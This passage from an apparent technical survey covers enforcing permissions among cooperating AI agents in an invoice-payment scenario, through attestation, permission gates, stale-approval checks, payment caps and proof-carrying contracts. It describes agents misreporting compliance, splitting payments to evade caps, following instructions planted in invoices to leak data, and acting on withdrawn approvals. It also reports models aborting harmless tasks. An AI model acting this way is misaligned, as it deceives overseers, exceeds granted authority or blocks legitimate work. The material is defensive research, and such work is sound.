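Signatures can make a model too trusting. In another part of the study, with 24 tasks, Claude and Nemotron received claims with or without a signed delegation of authority. When the claim was false, the signed version made them 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action. The increase was similar when the claim was true. The models relied more on signed claims but got no better at telling which were true, and they couldn't have, because they saw the same text in both cases. A stricter rule can also prevent useful work. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of the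 true claims.

### Attesting the code behind the agent

Attestation is signed evidence about an agent's identity, code or state. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares that evidence with expected values, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. In the invoice task, the buyer's server could be the attester and the bank could be the relying party.

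Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that the signature on an agent's own log shows that the agent's software held the key, but not what that software was. If the operator secretly swaps the model, the new one can write an equally tidy log. A security chip can provide evidence from a layer below the software. As the computer starts, the chip records hashes of the components being loaded, then signs the result together with a fresh random number from the verifier.

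Sokolov tested this with a software simulation of such a chip. The verifier accepted the expected state, flagged a changed model, and rejected both a replayed report and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. The experiment covered only these four cases and used a stand-in hash instead of a real model, so it demonstrates the protocol but not the security of real hardware. Sokolov adds that even real hardware would require trust in the chip's manufacturer and the verifier.

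Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version on Amazon's cloud hardware. Their problem resembles the buyer's claim about a reviewer, because a developer says that a safety filter checks its agent's answers and users can't see whether it does. The system works as follows:

1. The developer loads an open-source filter into an isolated area of the machine. The hardware computes a hash m of the program.
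2. The developer then loads its private agent, which can only communicate through the filter.
3. For each question x and response r, the hardware signs m together with the hash of x and r.
4. The user computes m from the public code, hashes the question and the response, and checks the signature.

The user learns that this exact filter ran, while the agent stays secret. Jin and colleagues tampered with the filter's code 10 times, and with attestations and responses 100 times each, and the check caught every change. Running in the isolated area made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the agent.

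A filter may run and still work badly. One of the filters caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. A dishonest developer can also study the public code to look for ways around the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety.

The three companies would do better to attest a small program than a language model. Suppose the bank publishes a program that reads the payment limit from its database, writes the proposal and signs it. With an attestation, the buyer and the supplier know that the proposal contains the database's figure, not one the payment agent chose. The buyer could also publish a program that holds each payment until an employee clicks "approve". An attestation then shows that no payment goes through that program without a click. These attestations don't show whether the database's figure is current or whether the employee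 read the invoice before clicking.

If the code is secret, its hash means little to an outsider. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how an auditor can inspect the code and tie its findings to the hash. Others can then check, without seeing the code, that the audited program is running, but they have to trust the auditor.

Attestation may also cover too little of the system. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions just before the agent runs. But it doesn't recheck agents that the request reaches later in another organisation. If the purchasing agent passes its checks and then asks the billing agent for help, those checks don't cover the billing agent.

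The evidence must also come from the machine at the other end of the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an individual IETF draft, examines seven ways of tying attestation to the opening handshake of an encrypted connection. Formal analysis showed that all seven are insecure because a client could accept evidence from a different machine. Several suppliers acknowledged the problem. Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake, and they stress that even a successful attestation doesn't show that an agent has the authority to take its next action.

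### Permissions derived from the task

Attestation doesn't settle which permissions a task needs, and the purchasing agent may ask for more than it should. Trusted software can work out the list from the task description instead. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if three sources agree:

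- a fixed ceiling for the department that the agent works for
- a classifier, which is a small language model that reads the task description and predicts the permissions it needs
- a list of forbidden combinations

The data consisted of 600 tasks at a fictional company and 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk and added up the weights of those the system withheld. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the total risk weight, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The list of forbidden combinations added no measurable benefit.

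The 84.4% also counts permissions that the system withheld by mistake. In 21% of the tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and the average precision, which is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, had to be at least 0.90. Neither the classifier nor Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan tested for comparison, met both conditions at any setting. Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted sensitive or unused ones.

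The classifier sees only the task description, so a poisoned invoice that the agent reads later can't widen the permissions, but whoever writes the description still can. If the purchasing agent describes the task as "check the invoices against the contracts", the software will grant access to the contracts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points to the same weakness in PAuth, another system that derives permissions from a task, where an ambiguous or manipulated request can produce overly broad permissions. The description should therefore come from a person or from the companies' framework agreement. Since the software only estimates what the task needs, the companies must also keep only the permissions that every principal allows.

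### A proof that assumes a truthful oracle

Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* proves that agents have good reason to cooperate if they can trust each other's commitments. The setting is the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

Suppose the buyer can assign an employee to review large payments, and the bank can set aside credit for them. Both steps cost money and are useful only together. The numbers below are invented and show what one side earns:

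| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 |

Both agents do best, earning 4 each, if both cooperate. But if one agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 4q on average and defecting is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2. Cooperating is better only if q is above 2/3, so two cautious agents may both defect and earn only 2 each.

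Ondras's solution is a binding wrapper, which is software that all agents must act through. Each agent attests that it will cooperate or defect, and an oracle (a trusted source of information) vouches for these attestations. A wrapper can then carry out the joint plan only if everyone attests "cooperate", and otherwise have everyone defect. With the same numbers, the choice becomes:

| | Other side attests "cooperate" | Other side attests "defect" |
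|---|---|---|
| Attest "cooperate" | 4 | 2 |
| Attest "defect" | 2 | 2 |

Attesting "cooperate" is now weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than attesting "defect" and sometimes better. Both sides attesting "defect" is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its answer alone, but both do better in the equilibrium where they cooperate. Two-phase commit removes the same risk in the same way, because no participant has to go ahead alone if another votes no.

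Ondras proved this in Lean for every two-player game whose payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, even if the two players' payoffs differ, and for groups of any size whose payoffs follow the same pattern. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a Lean development of the same theorem with no unfinished proofs. An automatic test confirms that all 56 definitions and theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms.

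The proof explicitly assumes, rather than shows, that an attestation faithfully reflects what the agent intends. This assumption is called TrustedOracle, and anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a particular oracle must first show that the oracle satisfies it. Ondras gives one simple oracle that does and one that doesn't, which shows that the condition excludes some oracles. He only sketches how hardware attestation and digital credentials might support such an oracle in practice.

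Attesting "cooperate" is guaranteed to do at least as well as attesting "defect" only if this assumption holds. Suppose the oracle reports that the buyer will cooperate, but the buyer never assigns a reviewer. The wrapper then signals the bank to go ahead, and the bank earns 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by attesting "defect". If this happens with probability e, attesting "cooperate" is worth 4(1 − e) to the bank, so it is the better choice only if e is below 1/2.

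The stag hunt also leaves out the agents with the strongest reason to lie. An agent that defects while the other cooperates earns 3, less than the 4 from cooperating, so it gains nothing by fooling the oracle. False claims about safeguards are often more profitable than that. If the buyer gets the higher payment limit and also saves the reviewer's salary, it might earn 5, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the theorem doesn't cover that game. The same wrapper would still make cooperation the better choice if the oracle were truthful, but the buyer would now have a reason to deceive it.

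The oracle can only be truthful if it knows whether the buyer has a reviewer. If it relies on the purchasing agent's report, it passes on the lie. If it uses the buyer's records, it needs the same evidence that the bank lacked. The assumption therefore moves the problem of misreporting from the agents to the oracle. This can help because the companies can examine one oracle more carefully than each other's agents, but a mistake by the oracle misleads everyone at once.

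### Accepting terms and adhering to them

The buyer's agent might also document that it follows the rules. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) distinguishes proof of acceptance from proof of adherence. Proof of acceptance is a record that somebody agreed to certain terms. Proof of adherence records, for each action, which clause the agent considered and why it went ahead. The idea comes from Kadaboina's work on a terms-of-service system for human users, which recorded who had accepted which version, though the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

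Anumati adds three kinds of record to A2A and MCP:

1. The service publishes a *policy document* with numbered clauses and a version number.
2. The calling agent writes a *consent record*. For every clause, it must state whether it understands the clause and whether it disputes it. A disputed clause blocks only the actions that the clause governs.
3. Before each action, the agent writes an *adherence event* with the relevant clause, its decision (permit, deny or escalate) and its reasons.

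An agent must consent again if the policy changes or if the agent gets a new model, new tools or new instructions. Kadaboina used the model checker TLC to check nine properties of this process. One is that an agent never makes a call without a consent record and an earlier "permit". The check covered up to three policy versions, two changes to the agent and four adherence events for each consent. In a demonstration with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the policy forbade combining customer data to profile people's behaviour. The system denied a call for that purpose and allowed one for statistical analysis.

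The agent writes the adherence events itself, which limits what they can prove. Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "Clause 4 requires a person to review payments above €3,000. An employee has reviewed this invoice. Permit." The signature shows that the agent's side knew about clause 4, but, as with any signed record, it doesn't prove that the review took place. It also doesn't prove that the agent decided for the reasons it gave, since a language model can write a justification for a choice it made on other grounds. The model checker can't settle either question, because it checks only that a "permit" comes before the call, not whether the permit was justified.

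In comparing the two kinds of proof, Kadaboina says that adherence records prove compliance, but concedes in the limitations that the model assumes good faith. An agent could record that it understands a ban and then break it. The agent also reports the hash of its own model, tools and settings, which the service can't verify. Kadaboina argues that a false record is still useful in court, because an agent that acknowledged a rule and broke it has shown bad faith more clearly than one that said nothing. This is a reasonable argument about liability, but it makes the record evidence for a dispute rather than proof of compliance.

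The record is more useful if someone else checks it before the agent acts. In one of Anumati's two modes, the service evaluates each adherence event and the agent must wait for permission. Fixed fields would make such checks easier. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) points out that free-form explanations are hard to verify and leave room for strategic misreporting, so it combines structured explanations with a limited number of audits. For example, the purchasing agent could give the review number, which an auditor could look up in the buyer's staff records.

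### When penalties deter

An audit comes too late to stop a false report, but the prospect of a penalty may discourage one. Suppose the buyer gains g by claiming a reviewer that it doesn't employ. An audit finds the lie with probability p. If it does, the buyer loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Lying is then worth (1 − p)g − pF on average, so it pays if

(1 − p)g > pF

With g = €2,000 and p = 0.2, the left side is 0.8 × 2,000 = €1,600 and the right side is 0.2F, so the penalty must be at least €8,000. In general, F must be at least (1 − p)g / p, so the minimum penalty depends heavily on how often audits succeed.

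| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that removes the gain of €2,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | €38,000 |
| 20% | €8,000 |
| 50% | €2,000 |
| 80% | €500 |

If the buyer can keep the €2,000 even when the audit catches it, cheating is profitable when g > pF. At a detection rate of 20%, the penalty must be at least €10,000 to remove that incentive.

Audits also penalize some honest reports by mistake. If 1% of honest reports lead to a penalty of €8,000, honesty costs €80 per report on average. This discourages honest companies from taking part and weakens the deterrent, because honest buyers can no longer be sure of avoiding the penalty. To restore the deterrent, the penalty has to rise to 1,600 / (0.2 − 0.01), or about €8,421.

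The calculation assumes that whoever decides to lie also cares about losing the money. An AI agent has no money of its own, and it may have been trained to finish tasks but not to avoid fines. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) notes that the law doesn't generally recognise an agent as a person who must answer for a breach. Even if the law did, the paper argues, a legal duty alone would not give the agent a reason to care about breaking it.

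The penalty therefore has to reach the operator, who can retrain the agent, restrict it or switch it off. Kadaboina cites a related rule in a United States uniform act on electronic transactions, under which contracts made by electronic agents bind the people behind the agents, even if those people don't know about the contracts. But an operator can react only after it learns of the problem, and the agent may have misreported many times by then. If a separate company runs the agent for the buyer, a fine on the buyer affects the company that can fix the agent only if their contract passes the fine on.

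A deposit makes the penalty easier to collect across borders. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which participants stake money or build a reputation on a shared ledger. The buyer could deposit €8,000 and lose it if an audit finds no reviewer. The survey stresses that a ledger can't verify information by itself, so someone still has to visit the buyer or inspect its records.

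Since compensation can't undo every harm, Ciliberto and colleagues would rather prevent the breach. In their system, an agent must prove that an action respects the contract before the action can run. The proof starts from facts that the contract accepts as true. In their travel example, a family doesn't want a hotel rated below 7 out of 10, and an AI model that both parties chose in advance rates the hotels. If that model rates a bad hotel at 8, the agent can still prove that the booking is allowed.

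## Enforcing the agreed permissions once work begins

However carefully the companies check their agents' proposals, the agreed configuration limits the agents only if every action has to pass through a gate. If the payment agent also had a password for the bank's ordinary payment website, for example, it could pay an invoice there without the request reaching the gate.

### What the gate checks

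The configuration for the invoice task allows reading invoices, emailing the supplier and making payments up to €3,000. Each company runs a gate for its own tools, so the bank's gate handles payments and the buyer's gate handles the purchasing agent's emails. Suppose that, after the start signal, the payment agent asks to pay €2,800 for invoice 117. The bank's gate runs five checks and refuses the payment if any of them fails or returns no result.

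| Check | Question | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Does the request refer to the configuration now in force? | It carries the digest of a draft with a €5,000 limit |
| Actor | Does the signature belong to a participant that may use this tool? | An agent from a freight company signed it |
| Exact action | Do the amount, invoice and receiving account match what the companies permitted? | The account number isn't the supplier's |
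| Expiry | Is the configuration still valid? | It ended at 18:00 and the request arrives at 18:01 |
| Revocation | Has a principal withdrawn the permission? | The bank suspended payments at 14:00 |

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose a gate with similar checks. It determines what an action would read, change, delete or disclose, then compares these effects with the current rules, the authority the agent received and the labels on sensitive data. The gate records every decision, including refusals, in a hash-linked log. Their proof sketch shows that every action taken has passed all the checks, provided that no critical action can bypass the gate and that the gate determines the effects correctly. Determining the effects is hard for something like a free-text email. When the effects are uncertain, they recommend a sandbox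 or a human decision.

In their design, the digest covers the log as well as the rules, so it changes after every decision. In the invoice task, if the gate requires an exact match, the payment agent's request would fail whenever another decision had entered the log in the meantime. A faulty agent could also delay the others by sending requests that the gate refuses, because each refusal also changes the digest. A digest of the configuration alone would avoid this, since it changes only when the companies change the configuration, but running totals would then need separate protection.

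### How limits get lost in handoffs

The agents could instead keep track of the limits themselves, through their instructions and the messages they send each other. Li and colleagues describe a failure of this approach that they call constraint drift, in which a rule stops governing what the agents do but may still appear in the original instructions. They identify five places where it happens, and each has a counterpart in the invoice task.

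| Where | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Memory | A summary shortens "pay up to €3,000 once the total is checked" to "pay the checked invoices" |
| Delegation | A helper that should only check totals also receives permission to send email |
| Communication | The purchasing agent copies confidential prices into a message to the billing agent |
| Records | The log shows a payment but not the approval behind it |
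| Optimisation | An agent learns to split a €4,000 invoice into two payments of €2,000 |

To measure one of these problems, Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks between agents. They compared a filter on the final output with a check on every channel.

| Runs that leaked | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
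|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final output | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on every channel | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The output filter made the answers look clean, but most of the leaks continued inside the system. The test replayed recordings, so the agents couldn't react when the check removed text, and a live system might do better or worse. The replay also tested only leaks and logging, not delegation or optimisation. A very strict check prevented every leak but also removed all the information permitted in the output. A check that distinguished between data fields kept all the permitted information and leaked in 1.7% of the test runs.

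### Approvals that go stale

A gate can check every request and still let one through on an approval that is no longer valid. Suppose an employee of the buyer approves invoice 117 at 10:00, learns at 10:02 that the goods arrived damaged, and withdraws the approval. The payment agent has already prepared its request and sends it at 10:03. If the gate only checks that the invoice hasn't changed, the payment goes through.

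Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security flaws that the makers of the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had already fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user couldn't see. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it.

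His remedy, commit-time authorization, requires a complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. For the payment, the justification would consist of:

- an approval that nobody has withdrawn
- the facts behind the approval, such as the invoice's version number, which must still be true
- any earlier steps that the payment depends on, which must be complete
- a match between the approved payment and the requested one
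- a valid path, meaning for example that nobody has cancelled this part of the task

All of these must belong to the same justification. Suppose the employee approves version 7 of the invoice, the supplier corrects it, and the employee approves version 8 but then withdraws the second approval. The approval of version 7 is still live. If a gate checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names version 8, both checks pass, even though nobody currently approves version 8. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that his rule excludes such mixtures if the policy requires the version number, the services that issue the evidence are honest, and no two justifications share an identifier.

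The check and the action must also form one indivisible step, or an approval can become invalid between them. One researcher tested this on three small systems, with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions for each defence. Rechecking the affected record shortly before the action let nine of the unauthorised actions through. A full check within the same step as the action stopped all 12 and allowed every authorised action.

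An indivisible step is harder to arrange when the buyer's system holds the approval and the bank's system makes the payment. The buyer's system can issue a reservation, a signed permission that soon expires and can be used only once, for this payment. The bank uses up the reservation in the same step as the payment. If a reservation is valid for a time τ and both clocks are accurate to within ε, the bank can use it at most τ + 2ε after the buyer's system issued it. With τ = 10 seconds and ε = 0.1 seconds, a payment could go through up to 10.2 seconds after the reservation was issued, even if the employee withdrew the approval in between. A shorter τ reduces this risk but makes more reservations expire unused.

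Santos-Grueiro also tested whether language models would stop without a gate. He gave five models 54 tasks, each five times: once with everything in order and four times with a fault, such as an expired approval or a changed target. This made 1,350 runs. Each model received the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort. It couldn't look anything up or ask for a new approval.

| Model | Committed despite a warning | Committed when all was in order |
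|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests. Qwen, a small and old model, ignored nearly every warning. The others mostly obeyed the warnings but also abandoned many harmless tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol aborted every harmless task because the experiment didn't let it check the approval again. The figures therefore probably overstate how cautious the models would be in practice.

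A second study of 1,440 runs gave the models ordinary tools and changed an approval or another relevant fact partway through the task. Without a gate or a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 affected tasks without authority, and Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, these numbers fell to one and zero. When the models had a tool for checking the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always used it and completed two tasks without authority, while Sonnet 5.5 seldom used it and completed 22. Telling agents about changes therefore helps, but an approval can always be withdrawn after an agent's last check, and then only the gate can stop the action.

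### Two payments under one cap

An agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a €4,000 invoice in two. Suppose the companies then cap the day's total at €3,000, and two copies of the payment agent each request €2,000 at the same moment.

| Step | First payment | Second payment | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads a total of €0 | reads a total of €0 | €0 |
| 2 | 0 + 2,000 ≤ 3,000, so the gate allows it | 0 + 2,000 ≤ 3,000, so the gate allows it | €0 |
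| 3 | the bank pays €2,000 | the bank pays €2,000 | €4,000 |

Each decision was correct for the total that the gate had read. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, point out that a database's usual protection against conflicting changes may not help, because the two payments can change different records and conflict only through the total that the policy reads.

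The companies could give each copy a fixed share of €1,500. This is safe, but it blocks both payments even though one would fit under the cap. Handling every request in the system one at a time would also be safe, but unrelated payments would have to wait for each other.

Peng and Wu require only that the result be the same as if the actions had happened one after another, with the policy checked immediately before each. In either order, the first €2,000 payment passes and the second fails, because 2,000 + 2,000 is more than 3,000. Their system, MasuGate, achieves this by having the owner of each tool declare which shared facts a policy reads and which ones an action changes. For a payment, the gate takes these steps:

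1. It finds the shared facts involved, here the day's total.
2. It locks them, so that other requests that use the total have to wait.
3. It checks the policy against the current total.
4. It makes the payment and updates the total together, or refuses.
5. It releases the lock.

Payments that count towards another buyer's total can proceed at the same time. A lock is a poor solution if a person has to review the first payment, since it could block the second for hours. MasuGate can instead reserve the money, so that the gate allows a new payment only if

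paid + reserved + new payment ≤ cap

With €2,000 reserved, the second request fails at once because 0 + 2,000 + 2,000 is more than 3,000. A request for €1,000 would still pass. If the reviewer rejects the first payment, its €2,000 becomes available again.

The proof orders all actions by when they took effect and places each refusal where the gate recorded it. Any action that could have changed a fact behind a decision shares a lock or reservation with that decision, so it can't have taken effect between the check and the payment. Each decision therefore matches the one the policy would have given at that point in the order. This is a proof on paper, and it holds only if the tool owners declare every relevant fact and every change to those facts goes through MasuGate. If the buyer also pays through a second bank that keeps its own total, the cap fails again, because a single system must count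 every payment the cap covers.

In one test, 256 requests competed for a budget that had room for 50. Two versions without coordination approved about 80 on average, while MasuGate approved exactly 50. In a second test, rival requests arrived while a person was reviewing a payment. Checking again after the review kept the total within the cap, but the rivals had used up the budget, so every approved payment failed. With budget reservations, every approved payment went through. A third test imitated a purchasing process with several shared limits. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 purchases on average, 12.6 of which relied on outdated information, while MasuGate completed 70.6, all of them valid. All three tests were scripted and used no language models.

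MasuGate stores the total and the payment in one database, but a real bank sends money through outside networks. If a network doesn't respond, the gate can't determine whether the payment went through. Peng and Wu suggest keeping the money reserved until the outcome is known and giving each payment an identifier so that a retry doesn't pay twice, but they leave designing and testing such a protocol to future work.

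### Permitted actions that do harm together

Actions can be harmful in combination even if each one is currently permitted and within its cap. Suppose the companies let the buyer alone decide who may read its contracts, and the buyer gives access to its purchasing agent, which may also email the supplier. An instruction planted in an invoice could make the agent read a rival supplier's contract and email the prices to the supplier's billing agent, using only permitted actions.

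*Bounded Agents* addresses this with a list X of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session, such as "read contracts" and "email outsiders". Its composition theorem concerns forbidden outcomes that require at least one particular pair of actions. If X contains such a pair for every forbidden outcome, no sequence of actions that the gate allows can produce any of them. The theorem makes three assumptions:

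- *Complete list.* X covers every forbidden outcome.
- *One at a time.* The gate finishes deciding on one action before it considers the next.
- *Fixed list.* X doesn't change during the session.

The proof is by contradiction. If a forbidden outcome occurred, the agent must have carried out both actions of some pair in X. But when the gate checked the later action, the earlier one was already in the session's history, so the gate would have blocked the later one. This argument is simple enough to follow by hand, but writing a complete list of pairs for X is difficult. Nobody has checked the theorem by machine.

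In a test of 544 data-theft attacks, none succeeded with the complete list, but 39.9% did with a single pair missing. The rule also can't stop harm that takes only one permitted action, such as paying the wrong supplier. In a related set of 510 direct-harm attacks, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list. An attacker can also evade the rule by splitting the two actions across two sessions, because the gate starts each session with an empty history.

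Banned pairs can also be too broad. A ban on reading contracts and sending email in the same session stops an agent from reading a contract after it has sent a harmless email. *Bounded Agents* also uses ordered rules for longer chains, such as reading a document, copying it into a new file and sharing that file. An ordered rule for the invoice task could forbid emailing only after the agent has read a contract. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked under the full set of restrictions, with a simulated person approving the actions that needed approval, its task completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower.

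In *Bounded Agents* all actions pass through one gateway, but here each of the three companies has its own gate. If the purchasing agent reads a contract at the buyer's gate and passes the prices to the payment agent, which emails them from the bank, neither gate has both actions in its history. The companies would need to share a history or put both actions of every forbidden pair behind the same gate.

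### A proof before every action

A list of forbidden pairs requires the companies to foresee every route to a bad outcome. "Proof-Carrying Contracts" (Ciliberto et al.) lets them describe the outcome itself. The companies sign a formal contract whose clauses must hold at every moment, such as "payments and fees total at most €3,000". The agent then works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. A third party that both companies trust can operate the Airlock, and both use attestation to verify its software before they sign.

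Before each tool call, the agent must prove that if the clauses hold now, they will hold throughout the call, whatever the tool may do and whatever the agent can't observe. The Airlock writes this statement, so the agent can't choose an easier one to prove. Suppose the buyer has spent €900 and the agent wants to pay €2,000 with a fee of up to €50. The highest possible total is 900 + 2,000 + 50 = €2,950, so the agent can prove that the payment is safe. If the fee could be €150, the total could reach €3,050, so no proof exists and the Airlock doesn't make the payment.

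The untrusted agent has to find the proof, because finding one can be hard while checking it is easy. Circumstances may change while the agent works, so the proof must also cover any changes that could occur within a set number of the Airlock's control steps, after which it is no longer valid. The Airlock runs one call at a time, so two payments of €2,000 can't both rely on the same remaining budget.

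Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The theorem assumes that:

- the proof checker accepts only correct proofs
- the descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can really do
- the Airlock starts the contract only when its clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls
- the Airlock runs as specified

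The proof of the guarantee goes through the calls in order. The first call starts with the clauses satisfied, and its own proof shows that they stay satisfied throughout, so the next call also starts with them satisfied. The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent because none of the assumptions concerns the agent. In the travel example, an email tells the agent to send the client's passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks the transfer without having to recognise the trick, because the agent can't prove that the stranger is the approved consulate.

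A contract can also protect the party that does the work, for example by preventing a buyer from withholding payment. The buyer could deposit the price of a delivery with the Airlock, which would release the money once the supplier's agent proved that the agreed delivery service had confirmed arrival.

The Airlock enforces the contract as written, even if the parties meant something else. If the companies meant to cap the day's total at €3,000 but the clause limits each payment to €3,000, the agent can prove that ten payments of €3,000 comply. A clause may also be consistent but give one party an advantage that the other overlooked. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates for common agreements, which would make such mistakes less likely. An incorrect tool description is just as serious. If the bank charges a fee that the description omits, a payment with a valid proof can bring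 the total above the cap.

An honest agent may also fail to find a proof in time, leaving the invoice unpaid even though the clauses hold. The design so far covers one agent under one contract, and the three companies would have to extend it before all their agents could work under the same clauses.

### Changing the agreement midway

Limits can change during a task. Suppose the bank lowers its payment limit from €3,000 to €2,000 at noon. If C is the configuration in force and C′ is the narrower one, then

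C′ ⊆ C ⊆ Lᵢ

for every other principal i, so the new configuration is still within everyone's limits. Nobody else needs to vote, and the bank's gate can apply it at once. If the bank instead raises its limit to €4,000, the wider configuration may exceed somebody else's limit. The companies then need new proposals and another round of two-phase commit.

*Bounded Agents* describes a similar rule in Progent, a system that controls what a single agent may do. Progent applies a change automatically if it narrows the agent's permissions and asks for approval if it widens them. In *Bounded Agents* itself, nobody can undo a narrowing within the same session. If a bank employee mistakenly entered €200 instead of €2,000, the companies would have to start a new session to correct the error.

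A change can also widen permissions in one way and narrow them in another, as when the bank raises its limit to €4,000 but now requires a person to approve every payment. The bank can split such a change, so that the approval requirement applies immediately and the higher limit waits for the vote.

Narrowing permissions immediately can block actions already under way. The purchasing agent may have just told the supplier that €2,800 is on its way when the bank's new €2,000 limit blocks the payment. Prior agreement can't prevent such late refusals if the bank may lower its limit at any moment. The bank could promise to honour payments for which it has already reserved money and apply the lower limit only to new requests. The lower limit would then take full effect only once those reservations had been used or had expired. If a request carries the old digest, the bank's gate should also refuse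 it and return the new configuration, so that the other agents learn of the change at their next request.

Widening permissions disrupts the work less than narrowing them. While the agents wait for the vote, they may do only what both the old and new configurations allow. A wider configuration allows everything the old one does, so they can carry on as before until every gate has loaded the new version. As in SPEAR-Q, each version must also have a higher number than the last, so that nobody can bring back an older, looser one.

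### Permissions that anyone can re-check

After several changes, the companies may disagree about whether an earlier payment was allowed. In JustAct, the framework of Esterhuyse and colleagues, agents attach justifications to their actions, and these can help settle the disagreement. Any participant that receives a justification can re-check it without knowing the rest of the record. Its statements are in a formal language with fixed rules of inference, so everyone who checks it gets the same answer.

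This lets participants keep most of their policies private. Esterhuyse and colleagues designed JustAct with medical data in mind, where a policy can itself reveal sensitive information. For example, a rule requiring a hospital to show a particular patient's consent before it processes a cancer file discloses that she may have cancer. They tested a prototype by recreating the usage scenarios of Brane, an existing system for processing medical data. In the invoice task, the bank could see the buyer's approval without the supplier learning about the buyer's internal rules.

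In JustAct, later statements and agreements provably can't refute an earlier permission. This isn't obvious, because new information can overturn a conclusion in many formal languages. For example, if a rule permits payment unless the buyer disputes the invoice, a new dispute removes the permission. In JustAct, a dispute on Tuesday can't turn Monday's payment into a violation, because an auditor judges the payment by the justification the agent had when it paid. If the bank lowers its limit to €2,000 on Tuesday, Monday's payment of €2,800 also remains permitted, but the agent can't use the old agreement to justify another payment.

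The theorem protects agents that acted in good faith, but it also makes withdrawing an approval harder. The payment agent chooses which statements to attach, so if the buyer approves an invoice and then withdraws the approval in a second statement, the agent could attach only the first. The justification would seem to pass, because the buyer did make that statement and the agreement is still current. The companies could avoid this by making approvals expire quickly, or by having the agreement require the buyer to confirm again just before each payment.
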